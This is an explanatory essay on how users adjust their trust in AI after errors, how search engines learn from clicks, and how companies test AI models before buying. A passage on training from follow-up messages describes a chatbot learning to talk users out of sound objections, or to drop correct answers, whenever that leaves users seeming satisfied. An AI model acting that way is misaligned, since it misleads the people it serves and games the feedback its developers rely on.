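If a user believes a product is right 95% of the time, one wrong answer should lower that estimate only to 94.5% when it rests on the equivalent of 200 past answers, but to 63% when it rests on the equivalent of two. A new user who gives up on a product after one bad answer may therefore be acting sensibly, while a long-standing user who does the same is probably overreacting.

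Recovery should be slow. In this model, it takes 19 right answers in a row to return to 95%, however much experience the user started with.

A small fall in trust can change how often checking is worthwhile. Suppose a check takes €1 worth of the user's time and catches 90% of errors. If the user thinks the AI is 95% accurate, checking is worthwhile when more than about €22 is at stake. If that estimate falls to 90.5%, the threshold drops to about €12. If users behave this way, catching one error makes them more likely to catch the next, and their ratings become better evidence of correctness for a while.

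*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) used this kind of benchmark in an experiment with 240 people. Participants worked through ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures. Each time, they could answer themselves or let a simulated AI answer for them. They then saw the right answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

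The researchers measured how firmly people held their first belief by asking how accurate they would think the AI was if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. In the example above, those estimates would be 95.2% and 90.5%. The closer the two estimates are, the more past experience the first belief is equivalent to.

People adjusted in the right direction, but only by about half the benchmark amount. At that rate, our user would fall from 95% to about 92.7% after an error. This is evidence against overreaction, but the figure covers responses to both right and wrong answers, so people could still have reacted more strongly to errors than to successes.

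### Five confident errors in a row

People may react more strongly when an AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions with a simulated AI's answers and its confidence in each. For each question, they decided whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether it was. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not look up the answers.

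Normally the simulated AI was right 70% of the time and less confident when it was wrong. One group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones given with high confidence, then 45 more normal ones. People in that group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only normal answers.

In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number of confident errors. The drop is their estimate of how much each group's bets fell afterwards.

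| Confident errors | Drop in average bet | Average bet on the last 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8¢ |
| 1 | 0.5¢ (not significant) | 6.4¢ |
| 3 | 0.8¢ | 5.9¢ |
| 5 | 1.4¢ | 5.3¢ |
| 7 | 1.2¢ | 5.5¢ |
| 9 | 0.9¢ | 5.8¢ |

Seeing one error had little effect on how much people bet, and seeing more than five lowered bets no further than seeing five did. Bets hadn't recovered by the end of the game. By then, people who had seen five errors were judging the AI's answers almost as well as those who had seen none (90% and 92% of decisions correct), but they were still betting 22% less.

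The lower bets look like an overreaction. Someone who just counted right answers would have ended the game thinking the AI was right about 64% of the time instead of 70%, a fall of less than a tenth. But people had also learned from the errors that the AI's confidence could be misleading, which is a good reason to bet cautiously. And since they were betting on their own decisions, the lower bets may partly reflect less trust in themselves.

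The game took about seven minutes, so it doesn't show whether the errors would still lower people's trust in the AI a week later. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken strong feelings of trust or mistrust.

### When trust spreads to other tasks

Users often do several kinds of work with one AI product, and the earlier sections did not show whether the errors they catch affect their trust in answers they can't judge. In another version of the betting game, each question was about either trivia or maths, and only one of the two subjects included confident errors. The average bet fell by 0.94 cents in the subject with those errors and by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, in the other.

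Biswas and colleagues found that trust also carried over from one task to the next. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

This gives optimists part of an answer to the problem of credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. A tenant who can't judge a chatbot's legal advice may still trust it less after it gives them wrong instructions for their printer. That helps if products that make more mistakes about printers also tend to make more mistakes about the law.

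But trust carried over from one task to another can be just as misleading. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right on 90% of picture questions, 60% of travel plans and 30% of grammar questions, so its success with pictures was no reason to trust its grammar answers. Users can similarly come to trust a chatbot's legal advice because it edits emails well.

### Judging an AI by whether it agrees

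Jones and colleagues found that people who never learned the right answers didn't lose trust in an AI that was always wrong. This may be partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. The first four conversations were about questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. An AI that was always right would agree with the two correct answers and contradict the two incorrect ones, while an AI that was always wrong would do the reverse. Anyone judging the AI by how often it agreed with them would have seen no difference between the two.

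If you are usually right, an AI that often contradicts you is probably often wrong, so agreement has some value as a test. But it is a poor way to find an AI that knows more than you do. Suppose you are right about 70% of yes/no questions and an AI is right about 90%, with its mistakes unrelated to yours. It will agree with you 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). An AI that repeats whatever you think will agree with you every time and be right only 70% of the time.

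Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion. Users who can't see an AI's record may judge it by its reputation instead. The researchers cite earlier experiments, including one by Lu and Yin (2021), in which people relied more on AI systems described as more accurate. A developer's marketing could have the same effect.

### Trusting less and using it anyway

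People don't always lose trust when they find out that an AI makes things up. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% of participants said that experiencing invented answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some of the last group apparently hadn't known about the problem until the survey showed them an example. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." Users who don't yet know that a product invents facts can hardly take this into account when they rate its answers.

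Someone who already expected mistakes can reasonably trust an AI as much after catching an error as before. Only 3% of participants expressed unrestricted trust, and some said their trust depended on how important the question was.

Asking people to pay for an AI tool is a stricter test of how much they value it than asking their opinion. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid for the use of an AI tool after seeing it make mistakes. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five, a total drop of only 22%. Bids differed by only a cent or two depending on whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks.

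People can rely on AI more or less than their stated trust suggests. In the 2015 forecasting studies, people who had seen the model's results were about equally confident in the model and the human, but mostly bet on the human. The 2025 meta-analysis also found that people favoured AI more strongly in studies of attitudes than of behaviour. By contrast, the news readers interviewed for *AI Versus Accuracy?* kept using AI answers that they knew were imperfect.

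It can make sense to keep using an AI even after you lose a lot of trust in it. Suppose an AI saves you 20 minutes when it is right and wastes 10 when it is wrong, and you can always tell which. It is worth using as long as it is right more than a third of the time. Your trust could fall from 95% to 60% and you would still come back every day, so a company that tracks only return visits would miss the change.

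Users may also stay because they can fix what the AI gets wrong. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up to the 2015 studies, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Most chatbots and coding assistants let users edit the result.

None of this shows how many customers a product loses when it makes a public mistake. Experiments with stakes of a few cents can't measure that, and a real fall in subscriptions could also be due to price or a better competitor.

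### Fixing errors and hiding them can earn the same reward

Suppose an AI gets 10% of answers wrong and users notice 20% of those errors. They see an error in 2% of answers. The developer can cut this to 1% by halving the number of errors or by halving the share that users notice. The last column shows what users would believe if they assumed that every answer without a noticed error was right.

| | Wrong answers | Share of errors noticed | Exposed errors | Unnoticed errors | Actual accuracy | Accuracy as users see it |
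|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 20% | 2% | 8% | 90% | 98% |
| Half as many errors | 5% | 20% | 1% | 4% | 95% | 99% |
| Half as many noticed | 10% | 10% | 1% | 9% | 90% | 99% |

If users punish only the errors they notice, developers will gain equally from either change, although the second leaves more than twice as many errors undetected. The second change may also be much cheaper. A developer could make it by removing links or making answers sound more consistent, and might not realise that this was why complaints had fallen. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they didn't see.

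By the same arithmetic, making errors easier to find puts a developer at a disadvantage. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 22% to 32%. If those were the shares of errors that people noticed, a developer who added sources would have to cut errors by about 31% to keep the number of noticed errors the same. Sources also raised ratings in the experiment, so adding them might still benefit a developer overall.

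Hiding errors preserves less trust if some surface later and do more damage than if users had caught them at once. Suppose 100 answers contain 10 errors, and users catch 2 of them at once. Suppose also that a tenth of the other 8 eventually surface, and that each of these does five times as much damage as an error caught at once. If an error caught at once does one unit of damage, the total is 6 units (2 + 0.8 × 5). Halving the number of errors lowers it to 3, while halving the share users catch at once lowers it only to 5.5.

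This works for a wrong train time or a bug that crashes a shop's website. It works less well for legal advice, where users may discover few of the errors. A customer buying legal products can test them against its own gold labels, as some firms do, and reward the developer whose product makes fewer mistakes.

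## Using behaviour in place of ratings: the experience of web search

Few users rate AI answers, so developers also study what people do after reading them. Search companies had the same problem long before, because hardly anyone rates a page of search results. But each search leaves a record of what the user clicked, how soon they came back and whether they searched again. The obvious interpretations of these records were often wrong.

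### Why the top result gets the most clicks

The simplest way to interpret a click is as a vote for a page. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* by tracking students' eyes while they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where New York's tallest mountain is. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more often.

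Google may simply have put the better result first, so in a second round the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole page for others. Separate judges compared the results by how promising their descriptions looked. The table combines the normal and swapped pages and counts the searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

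| Better result, according to the judges | Student clicked only the first | Student clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 34 | 2 |
| The second | 15 | 9 |

Students chose the better result in 34 of 36 cases when it came first, but in only 9 of 24 when it came second. This is *position bias*. Joachims and colleagues call it "trust bias" because they suspect that the students trusted Google's ordering.

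Clicks also depend on what else is on the page. When the researchers reversed the order of the results, students clicked on ones that the judges considered less relevant on average. A click may therefore mean that a page was good, or only that the others looked worse.

### Comparing what users clicked with what they skipped

Joachims and colleagues learned more from clicks by treating them as comparisons between results. People mostly scan results from the top, so someone who clicks the third result has probably seen the second and passed it over. If a user clicks results 1, 3 and 5, the analyst infers that 3 is better than 2, and that 5 is better than both 2 and 4. The click on result 1 gives no comparison, because the user didn't skip any results to reach it.

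In the first round, 80.8% of the preferences inferred from clicks matched a judge's. Two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time, so the clicks matched a judge nearly as often as another person did. Swapping or reversing the results made no significant difference. In the second round, judges also read the full pages, and 78.2% of the inferred preferences matched their verdicts.

Searches without a click, about 40% of those in the second round, were useful too. When a student clicked nothing, reworded the search and then clicked a result, judges who read the pages preferred that result to the top result from the earlier search 85% of the time.

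The rule that a clicked result was better than the unclicked one just below it also looked more accurate than it was. Someone who always blindly clicked the first result would have made this rule right 62.4% of the time, because Google usually puts better results higher. An AI developer can make the same mistake by testing a new signal on a model that is usually right, because even a signal that marks every answer correct will then seem accurate.

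To compare two versions of a search engine, engineers can use *interleaving*, which mixes both versions' results into one list. A coin toss decides which version goes first, and each then adds its highest-ranked result that isn't already on the list. They repeat this until the page is full. Each click counts for the version that supplied the result. Someone who always clicks the top result will favour each version about half the time, so position bias cancels out. If 1,000 users click once each and 560 of the clicks go to one version, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

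Developers can't interleave sentences from two chatbots as they can search results. The nearest equivalent is a pairwise vote with the answers in random order, as in Copilot Arena. But the user then has to read two answers instead of one, while interleaving requires no extra effort from the searcher.

### Time on the page and searches without clicks

A click happens before the user has read the page, so search companies also looked at what users did next. *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005) compared behaviour with users' satisfaction ratings. The best predictions of satisfaction with individual pages combined clicks, time spent on the results page, and how the user left a page or ended the search.

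Search engines often count a *satisfied click* when the user stays on a page for at least 30 seconds or doesn't return to the results. This excludes pages that people abandon at once, but time on the page (*dwell time*) is ambiguous. Someone may stay for two minutes because the page is useful or because they can't find what they need. Joachims and colleagues cite a study by Kelly and Belkin in which reading time did not indicate relevance, because it varied so much between people and tasks.

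Fox and colleagues tested behaviour against satisfaction, so their results support using it in place of a thumbs-up, but don't show that it can replace a verified label of correctness. A user who believes a false page may read it to the end and never return to the results, and the log will record a satisfied click.

Some users are satisfied without clicking anything. Someone who searches for a pharmacy's opening hours may find them at the top of the results page and leave. Researchers call this *good abandonment*. Counting every search without a click as a failure would penalise a search engine for answering quickly.

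But suppose the page says that the pharmacy closes at 6 p.m. when it closes at 5. The user still leaves without clicking, and discovers the error only when they find the pharmacy closed. The log looks the same as it would if the hours were correct, unless the user searches again. AI summaries make this problem worse, since people seldom open the sources, and a correct summary and a convincing wrong one can both end the search.

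### The bug that raised Bing's numbers

A bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once gave users very poor results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads had become more useful relative to the search results.

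Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, and the bug improved both measures. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere.

They explain the problem by splitting the number of searches into three parts:

searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session

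In an experiment, the company decides how many users see each version, so the number of users can't show which version is better. Searches per session should fall if people find things faster, but they also fall if people give up. A session here is a period of activity that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Kohavi and colleagues therefore chose sessions per user as the key measure to increase, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

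Suppose users normally have 10 sessions a month with two searches each, for a total of 20 searches. A bug reduces the number of sessions to 9.9 but raises the searches per session to 2.25. Total searches rise by 11%, to about 22.3, while the number of sessions, which is the better measure, falls by 1%.

The better measure, sessions per user, is also much less sensitive. In his slides for *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi reports that most Bing experiments barely changed it. He put the standard deviation at 0.25%, so a 2% improvement would be eight standard deviations from the average, and he would check for a bug before accepting it. A company that adopts such a measure needs a great many users and will often be unable to tell whether a change helped.

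Counting sessions per user can also reward a search engine for failing. Someone who spends an hour following bad printer instructions and then searches again has started a second session. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but had no good way to tell when one task ended and another began.

For an AI product, messages per conversation have the same weakness as searches per session. A chatbot that misunderstands a request may get four more messages than one that answers properly the first time. Return visits are a better measure, but they reflect only the errors that users notice and care about.

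### What the Google trial revealed

Much of the public evidence about Google's use of clicks comes from the antitrust case *United States v. Google*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in text advertising on search pages, as its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) recounts.

According to a court document quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, the data Google records include which link a user clicks, how long they hover over it, and whether and how quickly they return from the page. The document describes such data as a "critical input" at every stage of search. A Google ranking system called Navboost trains on 13 months of this data. Another document from the case, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*, says that Google's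 click signal was historically dwell time, the time a user spent on a page before going back to the results.

*Here's Why Scale Is Vital for Search Engines*, a repost from the plaintiffs' filing, quotes an internal Google document as saying that the company observed people's reactions to get around its "inability to understand documents". In web ranking, Google relied most heavily on clicks. Another part of the filing, *Google's Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*, quotes testimony by Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin that a search engine learns a lot about which results are good by seeing which ones earlier users read and which they quickly clicked back from.

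The plaintiffs had a reason to stress the value of clicks, because they were arguing that Google's contracts deprived rivals of this data. But Google's own documents support them on this. The evidence that clicks track accuracy is much weaker, because "quality" in these documents means how good the search results are, and a page can satisfy almost everyone who clicks on it and still be wrong.

### Whether clicks rewarded accuracy

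Clicks probably favour accurate pages when an error sends people back to the search results. If a page lists a restaurant's old phone number, callers will find out within a minute and look for another page. Clicks are a less reliable sign of accuracy for health questions, because readers often can't tell whether the answer is right.

In research published from 2013 onwards, Ryen White of Microsoft studied yes-or-no health questions, such as whether glandular fever causes bruising in children. He found that people favoured pages that answered "yes", and that those who had already decided on an answer were hard to persuade otherwise. The search results were also skewed towards reporting that a treatment helped, even when the evidence was inconclusive or showed that it didn't. Studies from that period found that more than half of search engines' top answers to yes-or-no medical questions were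 wrong.

*Belief Dynamics in Web Search* notes that people's beliefs affect which results they choose, and that combining many people's choices can skew a ranking learned from them. Suppose 1,000 people see two equally prominent pages about a remedy that doesn't work, and 600 click the page that says it does. A search engine that learns from those clicks moves that page to the top, where position bias might raise its share to 750 in 1,000. The page now seems to have stronger support, but the added clicks provide no new evidence about the remedy.

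Reading clicks as comparisons would help with the extra 150 clicks, which come from position, but not with the original 600, which come from people who really did prefer the wrong page. Interleaving has the same limit, because both methods measure people's preferences more accurately, including the mistaken ones.

But clicks may not be the main cause of the skew. More pages may claim that a remedy works than that it doesn't, or people may word their searches in ways that find those pages. *Content Bias in Online Health Search* examines both possibilities, along with the features that engines use for ranking. So wrong answers at the top of the results don't prove that learning from clicks put them there.

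Search engines also never had to rely on behaviour alone. In *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information*, Agichtein, Brill and Dumais used 3,000 queries and 12 million user interactions to show that adding behaviour to other ranking features significantly improved the order of the top results. Search engines have since worked on the credibility of health results in particular.

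Google also pays human quality raters to grade results under written guidelines, which set a higher standard for pages on subjects such as health and money. Search Engine Roundtable couldn't tell from the trial documents whether the raters' scores are used in rankings or only for later analysis, and Google has repeatedly said that the scores don't directly affect rankings. Either way, Google pays for these separate judgments even though it has an enormous supply of clicks. The judgments are useful as gold labels only if the raters check the facts, since a rater who judges by general impression can make the same mistakes as a user.

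### AI answers give users less to compare and more to say

Web search suggests that behaviour can stand in for ratings where users can recognise a good result. Clicks agreed well with human judgments of relevance once researchers allowed for each result's position on the page, and Google built a very successful product on them. But part of that success depended on showing people a list. A searcher who doubts one page can try nine others, mostly by different authors, and the engine can learn from each choice between them.

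The students in the eye-tracking study often chose the first search result even when a better one was just below it. A chatbot usually gives one answer, so its user has no second result to choose. If the user asks for another attempt, the new answer comes from the same model and may repeat an error in the first.

| In a search log | In a chat log | What the chat log leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
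| Skipping one result for another | Choosing between two replies | Most answers come without an alternative |
| Returning quickly to the results | Asking for another attempt | The first answer may have been wrong, or just too long |
| Rewording the search | Rewording the request | The user may have asked badly or changed their mind |
| Leaving without a click | Ending the conversation | The user may be satisfied, misled or fed up |
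| Coming back another day | Coming back another day | The user may not have noticed past errors |

Conversations also contain the user's own words, which clicks lack. A reply such as "that train doesn't run on Sundays" identifies what was wrong, which a quick return to the results page can't do. Users sometimes come back to report what happened, as in "I tried that and I still get the same error", which amounts to an unprompted rating made in hindsight. A language model can sort such messages into thanks, corrections, complaints and new questions far more cheaply than people can. Cursor already uses dissatisfied follow-up messages to compare versions of its coding agent.

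Follow-up messages show what the user thinks of the answer, but a transcript alone doesn't show whether the user is right. Many users also say nothing about an error, as in the car comparison by Spatharioti and colleagues. Like thumbs-down ratings, corrections can therefore help a developer find faults, but a lack of corrections is weak evidence that the product is accurate.

Training on follow-up messages adds a risk that search engines largely avoided, because a list of results can't reply to a searcher's objection. A chatbot may reply by correcting a real mistake, talking the user out of a sound objection, or abandoning a correct answer and apologising. The user may say thanks in any of these cases. If the developer rewards conversations that end with the user seeming satisfied, the model may learn to persuade or give in, whichever works. To catch this, the developer needs gold labels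 for a sample of conversations in which the user objected and then seemed satisfied.

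## How companies test AI models before they buy

A company choosing an AI model can test whether the answers are right instead of guessing from ratings. In an *internal evaluation*, it gives several models a sample of the company's own work and marks the results. The method is simple but can easily mislead, and it's hard to find out how many companies use it.

A hypothetical wholesaler receives 100,000 invoices a year and wants an AI model to copy the amount, due date and expense category from each one into its accounts. It has narrowed the choice to two models, A and B.

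### Choosing cases and writing gold labels

The wholesaler draws 500 invoices at random from the past year, so that the sample includes bad scans and handwritten corrections as well as tidy printouts. Staff who pick examples by hand may choose too many easy ones, and vendors have an incentive to do so. A vendor whose model gets 170 of 200 trial invoices right can easily fill a 20-invoice demonstration with successes. Vendors also shouldn't see the test invoices in advance, because they could adjust their models to fit them.

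Many tests are too small. A model that makes no errors on 50 invoices could still have an error rate of nearly 6%. Small tests are especially risky when a company compares many models. If ten models are each right 90% of the time and make their errors independently, the best score in a 100-case test will average about 94% by luck.

The old accounts are an unreliable source of gold labels because the clerks who kept them made mistakes. If 3% of the entries are wrong, a perfect model would score only 97%. The wholesaler therefore has two people read each invoice independently and a third settle any disagreements. They also write rules for unclear cases, such as whether "payable in 30 days" counts from the date on the invoice or the day it arrived.

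If two readers each spend six minutes on each of 500 invoices, labelling takes 100 hours and costs €3,000 at €30 an hour. If the cases were 500 legal questions, and one lawyer charging €150 an hour spent half an hour on each, the labels would cost €37,500. Buyers therefore have the least incentive to test models on the questions that users are worst at judging, because those questions need experts to label them.

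### Deciding what each error costs

A wrong expense category costs the wholesaler €4 of a clerk's time. A wrong due date costs €15 on average, mostly in late fees, and a wrong amount costs €120. The wholesaler should set these figures before it sees any results, because afterwards it may be tempted to choose figures that favour the model everybody already likes. It also needs a price for invoices that a model can't read and passes to a clerk, because without one, a model that does this may look worse than one that guesses.

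### Running the models blind

Both models then process the same 500 invoices. A computer can compare their entries with the gold labels, but if the wholesaler also wants the models to write to suppliers, people have to judge the letters. The reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote each letter, since they may be more lenient towards a famous name.

If a company has spent six months refining its instructions for one model, testing a new model with the same instructions will put the new one at a disadvantage. The company could take a day or two to adapt the instructions for each model, which is closer to what would happen after a purchase.

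The test should also use the exact service the company plans to buy. Companies that host the same open model can serve slightly different versions of it, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, an economic study by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025). For example, a host can limit how much text the model reads at once or reduce the precision of its calculations.

AI judges are a cheap way to mark letters and other free text, but they may share the faults of the model they are marking. For example, model A might read the due date 04/03/2026 on a German supplier's invoice as 3 April instead of 4 March, and a judge from the same developer might make the same mistake and approve the answer. Suppose the judge accepts every correct answer, half of A's wrong answers and a tenth of model B's. If A is right 92% of the time and B 95%, the judge will score them at 96% and 95.5%, putting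 the worse model ahead. To catch this, the wholesaler can have people mark a random sample of the same answers, including ones the judge accepted.

### Comparing the results

Model A gets 460 of the 500 invoices right (92%) and model B gets 475 (95%). If the wholesaler had tested each model on a separate random sample of 500, this difference would be about 1.9 standard errors:

0.03 / √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500 + 0.95 × 0.05 / 500) ≈ 1.93

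The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96, so the result would fall just short. But both models read the same invoices, which makes the comparison more precise.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 450 | 10 |
| **A wrong** | 25 | 15 |

Only the 35 invoices that one model got right and the other got wrong help show which is more accurate. Model B was right on 25 of those and A on 10, a difference of 15, which is about 2.5 standard errors (15/√35). The wholesaler can be fairly confident that B is more accurate without labelling more invoices.

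Model B's errors are more expensive, though.

| Error | Cost of each | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong category | €4 | 30 | 12 |
| Wrong due date | €15 | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong amount | €120 | 2 | 7 |
| **All errors** | | **40 (€480)** | **25 (€978)** |

If these rates held for all 100,000 invoices, choosing the less accurate model would save about €100,000 a year. But the saving depends entirely on nine wrong amounts, since A's other errors cost more than B's. If the models were equally likely to get amounts wrong, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to two about 18% of the time. The wholesaler would need roughly 1,400 invoices per model for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. It can limit the cost by checking only the amounts on the extra invoices.

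A firm with 2,000 invoices a year would save only about €2,000 a year by choosing A, which is less than the initial €3,000 cost of labelling. It might reasonably skip the test and buy the model a larger firm uses.

### Pilots and retests

The next step is a pilot, because a test on old invoices doesn't show what happens when clerks work with the model. The wholesaler randomly assigns each new invoice to a clerk using model A, a clerk using model B or a clerk working alone, then has someone check a sample of the finished entries. It includes clerks working alone because people make errors too.

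Many companies would be more likely to ask the clerks whether they liked the tool. Their answers are useful, but satisfied users may have been misled, as in the car comparison by Spatharioti and colleagues. If the wholesaler collects the clerks' ratings and checks the same entries for errors, it can find out whether the ratings track correctness.

Employees' impressions may also differ from a tool's value to the company. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey, found that 80% of those who used AI at work said it had improved their productivity. Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. An employee may save an hour without the company earning more. In *Firm Data on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), surveyed executives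 similarly reported that AI had little impact on productivity over the previous three years.

Vendors may offer their own measures. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) ranks business customers by how much text OpenAI's products generate per active user, and customers can request a comparison with the top 10%. OpenAI calls this a proxy for depth of use. An agent that fails at a task and retries also generates a lot of text, so a high ranking isn't evidence of correct work.

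After choosing a model, the wholesaler should repeat the test whenever the vendor updates it. Suppose an update to model A fixes 12 wrong categories but introduces six new ones and three wrong amounts. Its accuracy rises from 92% to 92.6%, but its errors now cost €816 instead of €480. The wholesaler already has labelled invoices on file, so it can discover this in an afternoon. Some products, such as Cursor's coding agent, change too often for a full retest, so their customers would do better to check a random sample of finished work every week or so.

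### What buyers say they do

Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of American business decision makers. Among those at companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78% called accuracy and quality very important in deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. Accuracy ranked first of 12 factors and total cost ranked eighth. Among the large companies that had changed their setup in the past year, 49% gave better quality as a major reason and 22% gave lower cost.

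These answers suggest that quality affects purchases, but the published results don't show how buyers judge it. Someone who says a new model is more accurate may have tested it on 500 labelled cases, read a public benchmark or heard it from a colleague.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) provides more direct evidence from its surveys of technology executives at 100 very large companies. The firm also invests in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes, so it benefits if large companies seem to be buying AI carefully and in quantity. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports that 75% of Anthropic's customers in the survey were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, while 46% of OpenAI's customers were using GPT-5.2. Many of OpenAI's customers had kept older models because these "work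 well enough". They may have concluded this from careful tests, or they may have skipped testing because the older models seemed good enough. a16z's 2025 survey had found that companies were starting to buy AI more like other software, with more rigorous evaluations and closer attention to benchmarks.

In its survey, McKinsey asked organisations whether they had defined processes for measuring the impact of their AI projects. Those that reported the largest benefits from AI were twice as likely as others to have them. Measurement might lead to better purchases, but the way McKinsey identified the successful group could also explain the result. It relied partly on how much of their profit organisations said came from AI, and an organisation that doesn't measure this can hardly give a high figure. The group also had only 92 respondents.

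There seems to be no good public estimate of how many companies test models against gold labels before buying, or how often the results change their choice. Researchers could find out by surveying buyers about how many test cases they used, who decided the right answers, and which model they would have bought without the test.

Government tenders could produce better evidence, because all bidders have to meet the same published criteria. A public body could run every bidder's model on cases that no bidder had seen and publish the scores. If it scored only written proposals, winning the contract would be weak evidence that the model's answers were right.

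Independent benchmarks for a profession could help buyers who can't afford their own test, if the test cases resemble their work. But a good score doesn't necessarily change what customers buy. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) compared benchmark results for legal AI agents with demand for law firms' services. It found no systematic evidence that demand had fallen faster since 2022 in the specialties where AI performed better. The paper suggests that AI may get better at individual tasks before it makes complex legal work cheaper to do in-house. This evidence is indirect because the study measured demand for lawyers rather than sales of AI tools.

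### How fast customers move to a new model

Purchase records don't rely on what buyers say. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) is an early analysis of data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one connection. It found that use of three new models rose quickly after release and levelled off within a few weeks.

The new models didn't always reduce use of competing models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, according to the later study by Demirer and colleagues. Use of other developers' models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash became popular quickly without an obvious drop in use of any competing model.

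Customers may upgrade within one family because they trust the developer and need to change little else. Those who wanted the best coding model may also have already been using the previous Claude. Either explanation could hold even if customers never tested the new model on their own work.

None of OpenRouter's ten most-used models in December 2025 had existed in February. The most-used model for programming changed soon after each major release, while people using AI for trivia and marketing were slower to upgrade. Programmers may notice improvements because they can run the code, but legal users also upgraded quickly, and legal answers are much harder to check. A quick switch therefore doesn't prove that customers had verified anything.

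### How many models a company uses

A company that uses several models can compare them. In data on companies that bought models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of these companies still did over 90% of their work with a single model, which the researchers interpret as a sign of experimentation. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and Fradkin is affiliated with Amazon.

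Light use of a second model in the Azure data might include internal evaluations, since running 500 invoices through it would be a tiny share of a year's work, but it might equally include an engineer trying something out for ten minutes. Azure also offered few popular models other than OpenAI's at the time, so the data miss companies that bought a rival elsewhere. In Morning Consult's survey, only 27% of the largest companies had a single main AI platform for the whole organisation.

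### Whether quality or price matters more

Fradkin found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used more than Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025, although it cost more ($3 per million tokens, or short pieces of text, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60% compared with 73%). Customers may have recognised qualities that the benchmark didn't measure, or their coding tools may have worked better with Claude. Gemini was also new, and its free version had usage limits.

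Other findings suggest that buyers will pay for quality. Open models, which any company can download and host, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet they made up only about a quarter of OpenRouter use in December 2025. The average price customers paid stayed fairly steady over the year while the models they used became more capable. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter data, also concludes that quality often matters more than cost.

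Price matters more when quality is the same. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that hosted the same open model and found that a 1% higher price went with about 1.1% less use. Some of this sensitivity comes from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, because the software chooses the host for many requests and takes price into account.

Newer data suggest that cheap models have become much stronger competitors. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models from the four leading American developers accounted for only 23% of OpenRouter traffic by July 2026, although their total use was still growing. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, a cheaper open model. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and young companies, so a bank or hospital may behave differently.

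Customers often keep older models even on OpenRouter, where switching models takes little technical work. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* suggests that experimenting may be expensive, that customers may have built their software around one model, or that the older model may suit them better. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found a similar pattern among open models, where an older version of Alibaba's Qwen was still in use after several newer ones had come out.

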